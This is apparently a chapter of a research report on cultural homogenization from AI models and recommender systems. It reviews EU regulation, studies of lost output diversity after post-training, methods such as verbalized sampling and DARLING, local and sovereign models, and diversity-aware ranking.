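The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. They must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, reduce those risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

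The Act's list of systemic risks does not include the loss of cultural variety. It covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic discourse, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The closest fit is the clause on fundamental rights, which mentions media pluralism. A platform could assess homogenization under that clause but does not have to.

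The risk assessments largely follow the list. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found four topics recurring in this year's filings from 12 services: guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. The generative AI material covers harms such as fake reviews, sexual images and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, a figure that could help someone studying culture, though it was unclear whether that included all AI-generated videos on the platform.

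Critics doubt that the assessments reveal much even about the listed risks. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed the first three rounds and described five major gaps. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the first two rounds and found no meaningful progress in how platforms describe and address threats to civic discourse and elections.

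The audits are harsher than the assessments. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 services received a negative overall opinion in the 2025 round and only one, the adult site Stripchat, received a fully positive one. KPMG (2026) reports that only 6% of opinions that year were negative, down from 11%. Both reports can be right if KPMG counted opinions on individual duties, since failing a few duties can make the overall opinion negative.

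A negative audit doesn't necessarily lead to change. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that X responded to critical opinions from its auditor, FTI Consulting, by hiring a different one. Since these audits check whether a firm has met its legal duties, a platform could also pass while its users' culture became more uniform.

Data access is the most promising of the three for measuring variety, and the slowest to arrive. The process for requesting internal data opened in October 2025. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained data. According to guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a project must help to detect, identify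 or understand the systemic risks named in the Act. A researcher who wanted to measure cultural variety would therefore have to present it as a question about, say, media pluralism, and persuade a regulator. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and data access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

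Regulators' priorities for 2027 don't suggest a change of focus. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which advises on how to apply the Act, chose three themes: protecting minors, consumer protection and illegal content, and trust in the information space.

The DSA now also covers one chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated in August 2026. ChatGPT must meet the additional duties by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that it counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services. Researchers may eventually be able to request data on ChatGPT's answers to Europeans, which would show what people receive in practice and not just how the model responds to test questions.

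The EU's AI Act covers generative models more directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance names four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last is relevant to goal-directed influence, but shared quirks, such as a model writing similar wedding toasts for everyone, fit none of the four. A developer could identify homogenization as a further risk to society, but neither the Act nor the code specifically requires it to measure variety.

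## Training and prompting a model for more varied output

When several companies' models give people much the same answers, the most direct remedy is to change the models or the way people prompt them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from chatbot logs, such as requests for stories, slogans and ideas. To measure how similar models' answers are, they put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers from each model to each query. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The 25 models' 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

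Part of that similarity comes from the queries, since any two descriptions of the same phone case will share some content. Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different queries. A fair baseline would be people's answers to the same queries. The rope and fan fiction tests made that comparison, and there too models' answers varied less than people's. It is uncertain why different companies' models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output, but companies keep the details private.

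### Why post-training narrows a model

People who rate answers tend to like familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" meant that a base model (one without post-training) gave the text a high probability. Typical answers may also be clearer, so some of this preference could be good judgment. But even a mild preference can have a large effect once developers train a model on it. In the standard theory of this training, the probability of an answer ends up proportional to:

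(original probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose three endings to a story are equally good, and the base model uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, training changes those shares to 78%, 17% and 5%.

Developers also usually combine everyone's ratings into a single reward, which can lead the model to write what a small majority prefers almost every time. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a rhyming wedding toast and 45% a plain one, and the model starts out writing each half the time. Under the same theory, it would rhyme 88% of the time with β at 0.1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.05. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the raters are split 55 to 45 and a single reward cannot represent that split. Jiang and colleagues had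 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers and found that reward models, the programs that stand in for raters during training, matched people's ratings less well when those people disagreed.

Another possible cause is that developers often train new models on answers written by other models, called teachers. A model with only one or two teachers may pick up their habits.

### How the Olmo 3 models lost variety

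In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the teacher explanation on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. Olmo 3's post-training starts with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes better answers more probable than worse ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks.

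Three lines of models descend from the same base model. The Think line was trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained to imitate 2.2 million more answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line skipped both early stages and was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers measured semantic diversity, meaning variety in what the answers say, on 15 tasks. The table gives the average changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

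| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The line with two teachers lost most of its variety at the first stage. The Instruct line's broader data restored some of it, but preference training removed more, and the two lines ended up with almost the same variety. Using more teachers may therefore only postpone the loss. The study also can't isolate the teachers' effect, because it compared existing models that differed in other ways too.

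RL-Zero produced varied output but performed much worse than Think and Instruct. Its models solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Karouzos and colleagues made them answer directly, diversity did not recover, apart from a slight rise in stories, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers. The loss of diversity was already in the trained model, so changing the format could not undo it.

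Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because a model that gets a sum wrong in eight different ways is more varied than one that gets it right every time. To exclude this effect, the researchers measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% for math, 38% on one programming test, and under 10% on another, where nearly all the lost variety had been errors.

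This split is impossible for stories and questions about values, which have no correct answers, and the losses there were large. Think lost 78% of its diversity on one set of value questions, and both Think and Instruct lost about 63% on story prompts. Think's stories became more varied in vocabulary even as their content became more alike.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives a more reassuring account of the lost variety. When asked contested questions, the base version of Llama 2 usually answered either yes or no. The post-trained version more often gave both sides in one longer answer, with little useful information missing. The models are old now, but the point still matters because an answer can be more balanced while repeated answers become more alike.

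*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic when answering a question such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. A model with *Overton pluralism* sets out all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A model with *steerable pluralism* answers from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a conservative one. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a particular population does, so if 60% of Canadians say yes, 60% of its answers are yes.

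Each approach has drawbacks. Setting out every view can give a fringe position more weight than it deserves. Steering a model toward the views of "a conservative" can produce a stereotype. Matching a population's views requires someone to choose the population, and it reproduces that population's harmful views too.

Distributional pluralism is the most directly useful kind for keeping a culture varied, because different users get different answers. Overton pluralism shows each reader more views, but everyone may get the same summary. It also suits advice better than art, since a single wedding toast can't include everything a reasonable toast might say. Developers can train for Overton pluralism directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to teach a single small model to present several defensible views.

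### Changing how a finished model answers

The easiest remedies, such as raising the temperature, leave the model unchanged. A higher temperature more than doubled coverage in the rope task, but the answers there were short. In longer text, one nonsensical token can spoil everything after it, so developers often add a cutoff that removes the least probable tokens.

The cutoff is hard to place. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues studied 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) and found sensible tokens mixed with nonsensical ones far down the ranking. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the nonsense therefore also excludes good options. These losses compound with each choice. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten choices, only about 11% of the good texts remain possible.

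The researchers looked for the sampling settings that gave the most varied output while keeping at least 80% of it valid. The best cutoff raised semantic diversity to 0.33, from 0.25 without a cutoff. A filter given the sensible tokens in advance reached 0.40, even though it acted on only the first two tokens of each answer. So the models could produce more variety than they did with the usual settings. In the Hivemind study, even a cutoff designed to increase variety left 61% of the similarity scores above 0.8. Newer models have the problem too. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

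With *verbalized sampling*, a user who wants a story about a bear asks the model for five stories with a probability for each, and can specify that every probability be below 10%. The user or a program then picks one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model whose output has narrowed gives the most typical response to any request, so when the request is for a range of stories, it gives a range of stories.

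In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting. In a test on poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45%. Under ordinary prompting, the score fell to 21% after fine-tuning and to 11% after preference training. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 30% after both stages. Quality fell somewhat in smaller models and less in larger ones.

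Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the model wrote five at once, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for as many as possible covered 93% of the right answers, and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

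Users can therefore start by asking for several options without probabilities, unless they want poems. The drawback is that the model writes five drafts for each one that someone uses. If everyone picks the most familiar of the five, much of the variety disappears again, so a program that picks at random would preserve more of it.

Of the three kinds of pluralism, verbalized sampling comes closest to the distributional kind, but it recovers the distribution of the training text. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A community that rarely appears on the web would still rarely appear in the answers.

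### Changing the training

Training can make variety the default, so that people who have never heard of verbalized sampling benefit too. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a training method developed at Meta. The model writes several answers to a request, and a second model judges which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's distinctness score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In a group of four programming jokes where two play on the double meaning of "bug", those two score 2/3 and the others score 1. The training multiplies this score by a quality score and reinforces the answers with the highest products. An original answer with no merit therefore scores zero.

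The researchers compared DARLING with reinforcement learning that rewarded only quality. They started from Llama models that had already been through post-training.

| | Distinct answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Distinct answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

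The win rates come from an AI judge on a standard test of helpfulness, where DARLING improved both variety and quality. Before the training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times when a shopper asked where to look for a leather wallet. Afterwards it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

DARLING rewards answers for being different from one another, so it isn't designed to match any population. The second model also determines which differences count. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that variety is meaningful only relative to a context, and that the people affected should help choose which differences matter. In his experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, and by default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. A reward for varied plots could leave that pattern unchanged.

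*Spectrum tuning* serves distributional and steerable pluralism more directly. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks with naturally varying answers, including opinion surveys, poems and random draws. During training, the model reads a task description and then a series of answers from the same source in random order, and learns to predict each answer. Many answers could come first, so the model does best if it spreads its probabilities over all of them. It learns from the later answers to adjust to the examples it has already seen, such as one person's earlier survey responses.

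On 22 tasks with checkable answers, the researchers drew 100 answers from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. A spectrum-tuned Gemma model averaged 40.5, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary post-trained version. The gain was smaller for Llama, at 37.4 compared with 24.0. The spectrum-tuned models were also much better at matching how people's opinions divide. But they were worse at general tasks and often ignored specific instructions such as "in five words". The researchers suggest that giving the best single answer and covering many answers may conflict so deeply that developers need a separate model for each.

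*Annotation-anchored training* starts earlier, while the model is first learning from web text. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) put short tags, such as topic, location and characters, before each passage. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text. Post-training then teaches it to write good answers that fit given tags, without changing how it chooses tags. When someone requests a story, the model first draws tags, perhaps Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, and then writes a story based on them.

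For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary post-training and the base model. Average scores on standard tests were almost identical, at 62.3% and 62.4%. The main drawback is that developers have to build the method in from the start. Adding tags only in post-training gave little benefit, so the method can't fix existing models. The test models were also tiny by current standards, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on larger ones. Larger models would have more to gain from it, because the researchers found that ordinary post-training narrows their output more.

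Fine-tuning a model on varied human answers is simpler than any of these. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured how often two answers to the same survey question match. Three of the four models tested gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough training on people's responses, all four came close to the human rate.

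Fine-tuning may copy the variety of its data, whether high or low. That would reconcile the previous result with the finding by Springer and colleagues that more fine-tuning examples made models less varied. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on story collections with 5, 14 or 48 topics, more varied collections led to more varied output. A developer who wants distributional pluralism therefore needs answers from the population it hopes to represent. Such answers exist for large surveys but are much harder to find for wedding toasts in Yoruba.

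### When variety is unwanted and why developers might add it

A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug needs the same correct answer every time. Narrowing can also help with programming, and *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that it led models to write efficient code more often. But narrowing on a factual question helps only if the model settles on the correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on questions built around popular misconceptions. Every model did worse when they took the most common of its 16 answers than when they took a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconceptions. Developers who want reliable facts should reward accuracy directly and reward distinctness only on requests with many good answers.

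Developers have reasons of their own to want variety. DARLING raised scores on competition math as well as on chat, probably because a model that tries different approaches during training finds better ones. Varied answers also make repeated attempts more useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the Olmo base model's accuracy on grade-school math by 24%, while Think, which was already at 93%, gained only 0.4%. Varied output is better training material too. Small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on AI-written math questions averaged 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompting and 37.5% when they came from the best version of verbalized sampling.

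These reasons are weaker for culture. A couple who like their wedding toast can't know that thousands of other couples got a similar one, so they won't complain or switch to another company. Spectrum tuning may require a developer to maintain a second model, and annotation-anchored training requires it to restart training from scratch. DARLING is the easiest to justify commercially because it improved the scores that developers already compete on. But DARLING used separate models for math and chat, so a developer could train for varied proofs without making toasts more varied.

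## Using many models, open weights and local models

Even if developers have little reason to make each model more varied, people could get variety by using different models. *Model pluralism* means having many models in use that differ in what they produce, not only in who made them.

### Whether more models bring more variety

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, gave sixteen models from ten families fifteen short descriptions of psychotherapy patients, written in Spanish. Working alone, each model interpreted each case as an experienced supervisor would, and could choose among ten schools of therapy. In each of 450 rounds, the researchers calculated a Vendi score, which measures variety, for the models' interpretations of one case. The average was 1.69, so the sixteen models' interpretations were less varied than two completely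 different ones would be. Sixteen interpretations of a case by a single model averaged 1.43.

The true gain from using different models is probably a little larger than measured. The order of the ten schools varied across the single-model runs, which added some variety, but was the same for all the models in a round.

Sixteen essays about one patient, in one format, will have similar embeddings even if they recommend different things, so a score of 1.69 does not mean that the essays contained fewer than two ideas. Cases a therapist wrote to allow several readings scored no higher than the others, so either the score misses differences that matter to therapists or those cases were less open than intended. No therapists wrote interpretations for comparison, so it is also unclear what sixteen people would have scored.

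The Hivemind study also lacked human answers for comparison, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers, and its results suggest that the narrowing is real. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two tiny models whose answers in languages other than English were incoherent.

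Mixing providers helps somewhat. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that models from different providers write less similar text than models from the same provider. But the gain seems modest when each model works alone, and it was also modest when researchers pooled models to cover more human answers.

### Why mixing models helped more in groups

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Groups of three AI agents discussed a machine learning topic and wrote a research proposal. When all three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and played first-year PhD students, 50 proposals on a topic had an average Vendi score of 2.75. When the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose to 3.40, with gains on 19 of the 20 topics.

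A smaller test on five topics compared different kinds of groups. Mixing models raised variety by 34% among agents playing senior experts from different fields. It raised variety by 15% in groups with a leader, though that gain could be due to chance, and lowered it by 4% among the students. The researchers conclude that mixing helps where authority pushes agents to agree. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, agents opened with deferential phrases such as "Building on", and almost never opened by disagreeing. But the larger test found a clear gain among students too. It deserves more weight because it covered four times as many topics and twice as many proposals on each.

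The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their raw scores. In the Spanish study, sixteen models gave 18% more variety than one. In the larger test of agents, three models gave just under 24% more than one. The agent study's raw scores are higher partly because 50 proposals on a topic like robotics can differ in more ways than sixteen readings of one patient.

The agents in the second study also talked to one another, which can reduce variety. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, gave models detailed personas and counted the kinds of opinion they expressed. The personas raised that number by 46% when each answered separately, but by only 15% when five of them held a discussion. Different models may converge less in discussion than copies of one model do, which would give mixing an extra benefit. Alternatively, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 may be more varied than DeepSeek-V3. Chen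 and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out because it has no groups made up entirely of either.

A firm that runs teams of agents should therefore consider mixing models, and should have the agents write down their first ideas before they see one another's. Most people who want a toast or a story ask one chatbot in private, so the smaller gain from independent models is a better estimate of what a variety of models would do for them.

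### What open weights allow

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and share the result. A poetry society could retrain one on its members' verse and keep using that version for decades, whereas a company can at any time change or withdraw a model it hosts. Old copies preserve habits that newer models may have lost, and they help researchers work out when a quirk first appeared.

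Retrained variants of a model may still be much alike, because retraining on, say, a few thousand poems won't change most of what the original model learned from an enormous body of text. Many communities also start from the same few models and may retrain them on answers from the same popular chatbot.

A finished assistant has usually already lost variety in post-training. A community that builds on the base model avoids that loss but has to do the post-training itself.

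We have little direct evidence on how much the descendants of a model vary. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that two models from the same line, such as two sizes of Gemma, tended to be similarly far from the rest of the group. This supports the worry only weakly, because the finding rests on five pairs and two models can be equally far from the others in different directions. The models in each pair also came from the same developer, not from independent communities. A better test would compare, say, thirty community versions of one model with thirty unrelated models.

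### How good local models are

Companies and public institutions in many countries have built "sovereign" models, often expecting a homegrown model to understand the local culture best. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, using multiple-choice questions in each country's language, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

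| Language of the questions | Local or regional model | Its accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

The researchers also had 15 native speakers rate longer answers from 1 to 5. For cultural fit on Norwegian questions, GPT-4o scored 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8, but the comparison was unequal because the Nordic model was small and came from Sweden. HyperClovaX, a large Korean model, did much better. Its cultural fit score was lower than GPT-4o's for answering questions (4.3 to 4.8) but higher for continuing a Korean novel (4.7 to 4.3). With so few raters, neither difference is reliable.

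The Nordic and Thai models are both retrained versions of Llama 3. Neither did better on questions in its own language than the original, which scored 62.4% in Norwegian and 47.1% in Thai. This comparison is the closest these studies come to testing community versions of an open model, although it measures knowledge and not variety. Retraining also seems to have weakened the models' safeguards, since attempts to trick them into harmful answers succeeded two to three times as often.

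All of these models are now old. A newer test covers about 80 models and 13 languages. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, wanted to separate what a model knows about a culture from how well it handles the language. A model might know a lot about Greek customs but answer badly in Greek because its Greek is poor. They asked cultural and general questions in both English and the local language, and calculated:

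knowledge advantage = (local score − English score on cultural questions) − (local score − English score on general questions)

The scores adjust for how hard the questions are. Krikri, a Greek adaptation of Llama, scored 0.39 higher in Greek than in English on cultural questions but 0.44 lower on general ones, so Greek's relative advantage on cultural questions was 0.83. The same advantage averaged about 0.51 for general-purpose models.

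Of the five adapted models in the study, the two Greek models and the Polish one scored 0.32 to 0.44 above the general-purpose average for their language, while the Persian and Arabic models scored 0.16 below theirs. All five answered cultural questions better in their own language than in English, so adaptation seems to improve fluency more reliably than knowledge.

These figures compare how the same model performs in different languages, so they cannot show whether Krikri answers questions about Greece better than a large global model. The four leading commercial models in the test also answered most cultural questions better in the local language than in English, so a country that builds a model today shouldn't assume that global models work well only in English.

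### Whether local models have different values

A local model could add variety even if it knows less than a global one, as long as it has different tastes or values. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", and the Chinese ones tended to disagree. The two groups of models differed in much the same directions as people in the two countries do in surveys. But that comparison used only the statements on which the groups disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast.

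Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found no such match between a model and its home country. They gave eight models a standard survey that places countries on six scales of values, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The answers of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek differed from China's scores by an average of more than 40 points per scale, but from those of the United States by less than 20. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor substitute for testing its output.

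### How training data loses its cultural content

Local developers often retrain on the same public datasets as everyone else, and those may contain little about any culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from datasets used at different stages of training. The labels recorded whether each item had cultural content, such as a festival, a local dish or a social norm. The share with cultural content was about 65% in a collection of web text for early training, 12% in a fine-tuning set and 0.8% in a reasoning set.

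The decline is uneven, since one preference-training dataset had 18%. It also results partly from the method, because the researchers labelled whole documents from the web but only the user's request in the later datasets. A request such as "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" might count as having no cultural content even if the answer was full of customs. The datasets also come from different developers, so the figures don't track any one model's training.

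The growth of math and other technical material explains much of the drop, but the share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% in the web text to 49% in the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning sets don't have to have a low share. The one that volunteers around the world wrote for the Aya project had 68%.

Sahu and colleagues then tested whether the labels could help by fine-tuning a small multilingual model on a translated version of the fine-tuning set, once with labels attached to the requests and answers and once without. With labels, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on a test of social norms and by 6 on a test of social bias. It fell by 1 point on everyday cultural knowledge and didn't change on math. Labels may help a model use what it has learned about social norms, but they can't add facts that are missing from the data.

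Further training a finished model on only the culturally labelled items barely changed its cultural scores and lowered its math score by 5 points. A community with a limited budget would probably do better to write new material than to filter a general dataset. None of these tests measured how varied the models' output was.

### Prompting a global model for a culture

*Cultural prompting* is much cheaper than training. A user or developer tells the model to answer as someone from a particular country would. Luther and Brown tried this with their eight models and measured how far the models' survey answers were from each country's real figures. The table gives the change in total distance across the eight models, so a negative number is an improvement.

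| Country in the prompt | Change in distance from its real values |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

Even after improving, the models remained far from Japan and China. With the French prompt, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. Results also varied by model, and Llama 3.1 moved away from the intended country in five of the six cases. These models are old, so anyone considering the method should repeat the test on current ones.

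Cultural prompting makes a model more steerable, but it may not make a country's culture more varied. If every user in India gets the same instruction, the model could give all of them the same idea of an average Indian. Comparing the model's answers with survey averages can't reveal this, because the answers could match the averages perfectly without reflecting the differences between a Tamil fisherman and a Delhi lawyer.

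### A checklist for a new model

Someone deciding whether to fund, adopt or recommend a new model for the sake of variety can work through these steps:

1. **Collect comparable answers.** Put the same requests to the new model, the models people already use, and people from the community it should serve. Take the same number of answers from each.
2. **Remove broken answers.** Nonsense looks like variety. In the Spanish study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most unusual model in a tenth of the rounds, but in only one round once the researchers had removed faulty output.
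3. **Swap, don't add.** Replace half of the existing models' answers with the new model's and keep the total the same. If the effective number doesn't rise, rerunning the existing models would do as well.
4. **Look for answers that only the new model gives.** Some will appear by chance. When Yao split one set of answers in half at random, about 30% of the kinds of opinion in one half had no match in the other. The new model should beat that figure, and some of its new answers should be ones that people also give.
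5. **Test it alongside the models it will join.** GPT-4o was the most unusual model in 67% of rounds in an earlier three-model trial, but in 20% once the group had sixteen members.
6. **Try the cheap alternatives.** Give an existing model a cultural prompt, or ask it for several options, and see whether the new model still adds anything.
7. **Check quality and safety.** Have local people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and repeat the safety tests after any retraining.
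8. **Estimate how many people will use it.** If one model has 80% of users and four others have 5% each, the effective number of models is at most 2.2, however different the five are.

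## Changing what recommender systems select

Changing what a recommender selects is the main remedy for blind selection, because it directly changes the ranking that makes some variants more common. More varied models won't help a site's readers if the site's recommender shows everyone the same twenty stories.

### Adding a diversity term

If a recommender ranks items only by relevance, meaning how well it predicts each one will suit the user, a reader who enjoys one story about a haunted lighthouse can get a page full of haunted lighthouses. A common fix, *maximal marginal relevance*, picks the items one at a time and subtracts points from candidates that resemble earlier picks:

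score = L × relevance − (1 − L) × highest similarity to items already chosen

L is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much relevance counts. Suppose L is 0.7 and the list already contains one lighthouse story. A near-copy has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325. A comedy about beekeepers has a relevance of only 0.6, but its similarity is 0.1, so it scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 and takes second place. The near-copy would have won if L had been above about 0.76, so a site could adopt the rule but set L so high that the rule has very little effect.

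The rule also works on only one list at a time. If every reader gets the same lighthouse story followed by the same comedy, each page is varied, but the readers as a group still see few different stories. The rule doesn't reduce sameness that the site's embeddings don't capture, such as twenty different plots in the same style of AI-written prose.

### What else a ranker could reward

Variety for each user is one of several objectives that a platform could add to its ranking.

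| Objective | What the ranker promotes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variety for each user | Items unlike the others on the page | Everyone gets the same varied page |
| Exposure for small producers | Work that few people have seen | Spammers open thousands of small accounts |
| Bridging | Items that opposing groups both like | Work that matters to only one group loses out |
| Stated preferences | Items that users say they want | Users ask for more of what they already agree with |

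Bridging, the least familiar of these, favors posts that appeal to more than one group. Suppose 60% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size would like one post, while 35% of each group would like a second. A ranker that averages the groups scores both posts at 35%. A bridging ranker could multiply the two percentages instead, which gives the first post 0.06 and the second about 0.12. That may be a good way to rank political arguments, but a poem in a regional dialect would probably score like the first post. Bridging could therefore make a feed both less hostile and more culturally uniform.

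Efforts to prevent homogenization should start by giving small producers more exposure, because this directly changes how attention is spread across the whole population. The platform would need to verify that the producers are separate people, since one person with an AI music generator can pose as a thousand unknown bands.

Much of the direct evidence about culture comes from music. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a study by Hosanagar and colleagues in which personalized recommendations led people to buy more and made the mix of things they bought more alike. The survey also covers a Spotify experiment that randomly assigned users to one of three rankers. Ranking songs by how well they fit the user's tastes worked better than ranking them by popularity, both for people who listened widely and those who kept to particular genres, and people streamed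 more songs overall. A service may therefore be able to rely less on popularity without losing listening time, although the number of streams doesn't show how varied the songs were.

These results may not hold on other services. Earlier research on a public dataset concluded that some recommenders push listeners toward local music and others push them away from it. Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, compared that dataset with listening data from the streaming service Deezer and found significantly different patterns of local listening. They also warn that unreliable labels for which music is local can lead to wrong conclusions.

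### Experiments with social media feeds

Research on feeds has concentrated on politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 806 Twitter users judged the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the recent ones and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18.

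The researchers then made a third list from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. This list was happier, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile posts, the list became much less hostile without including more posts from the user's own side.

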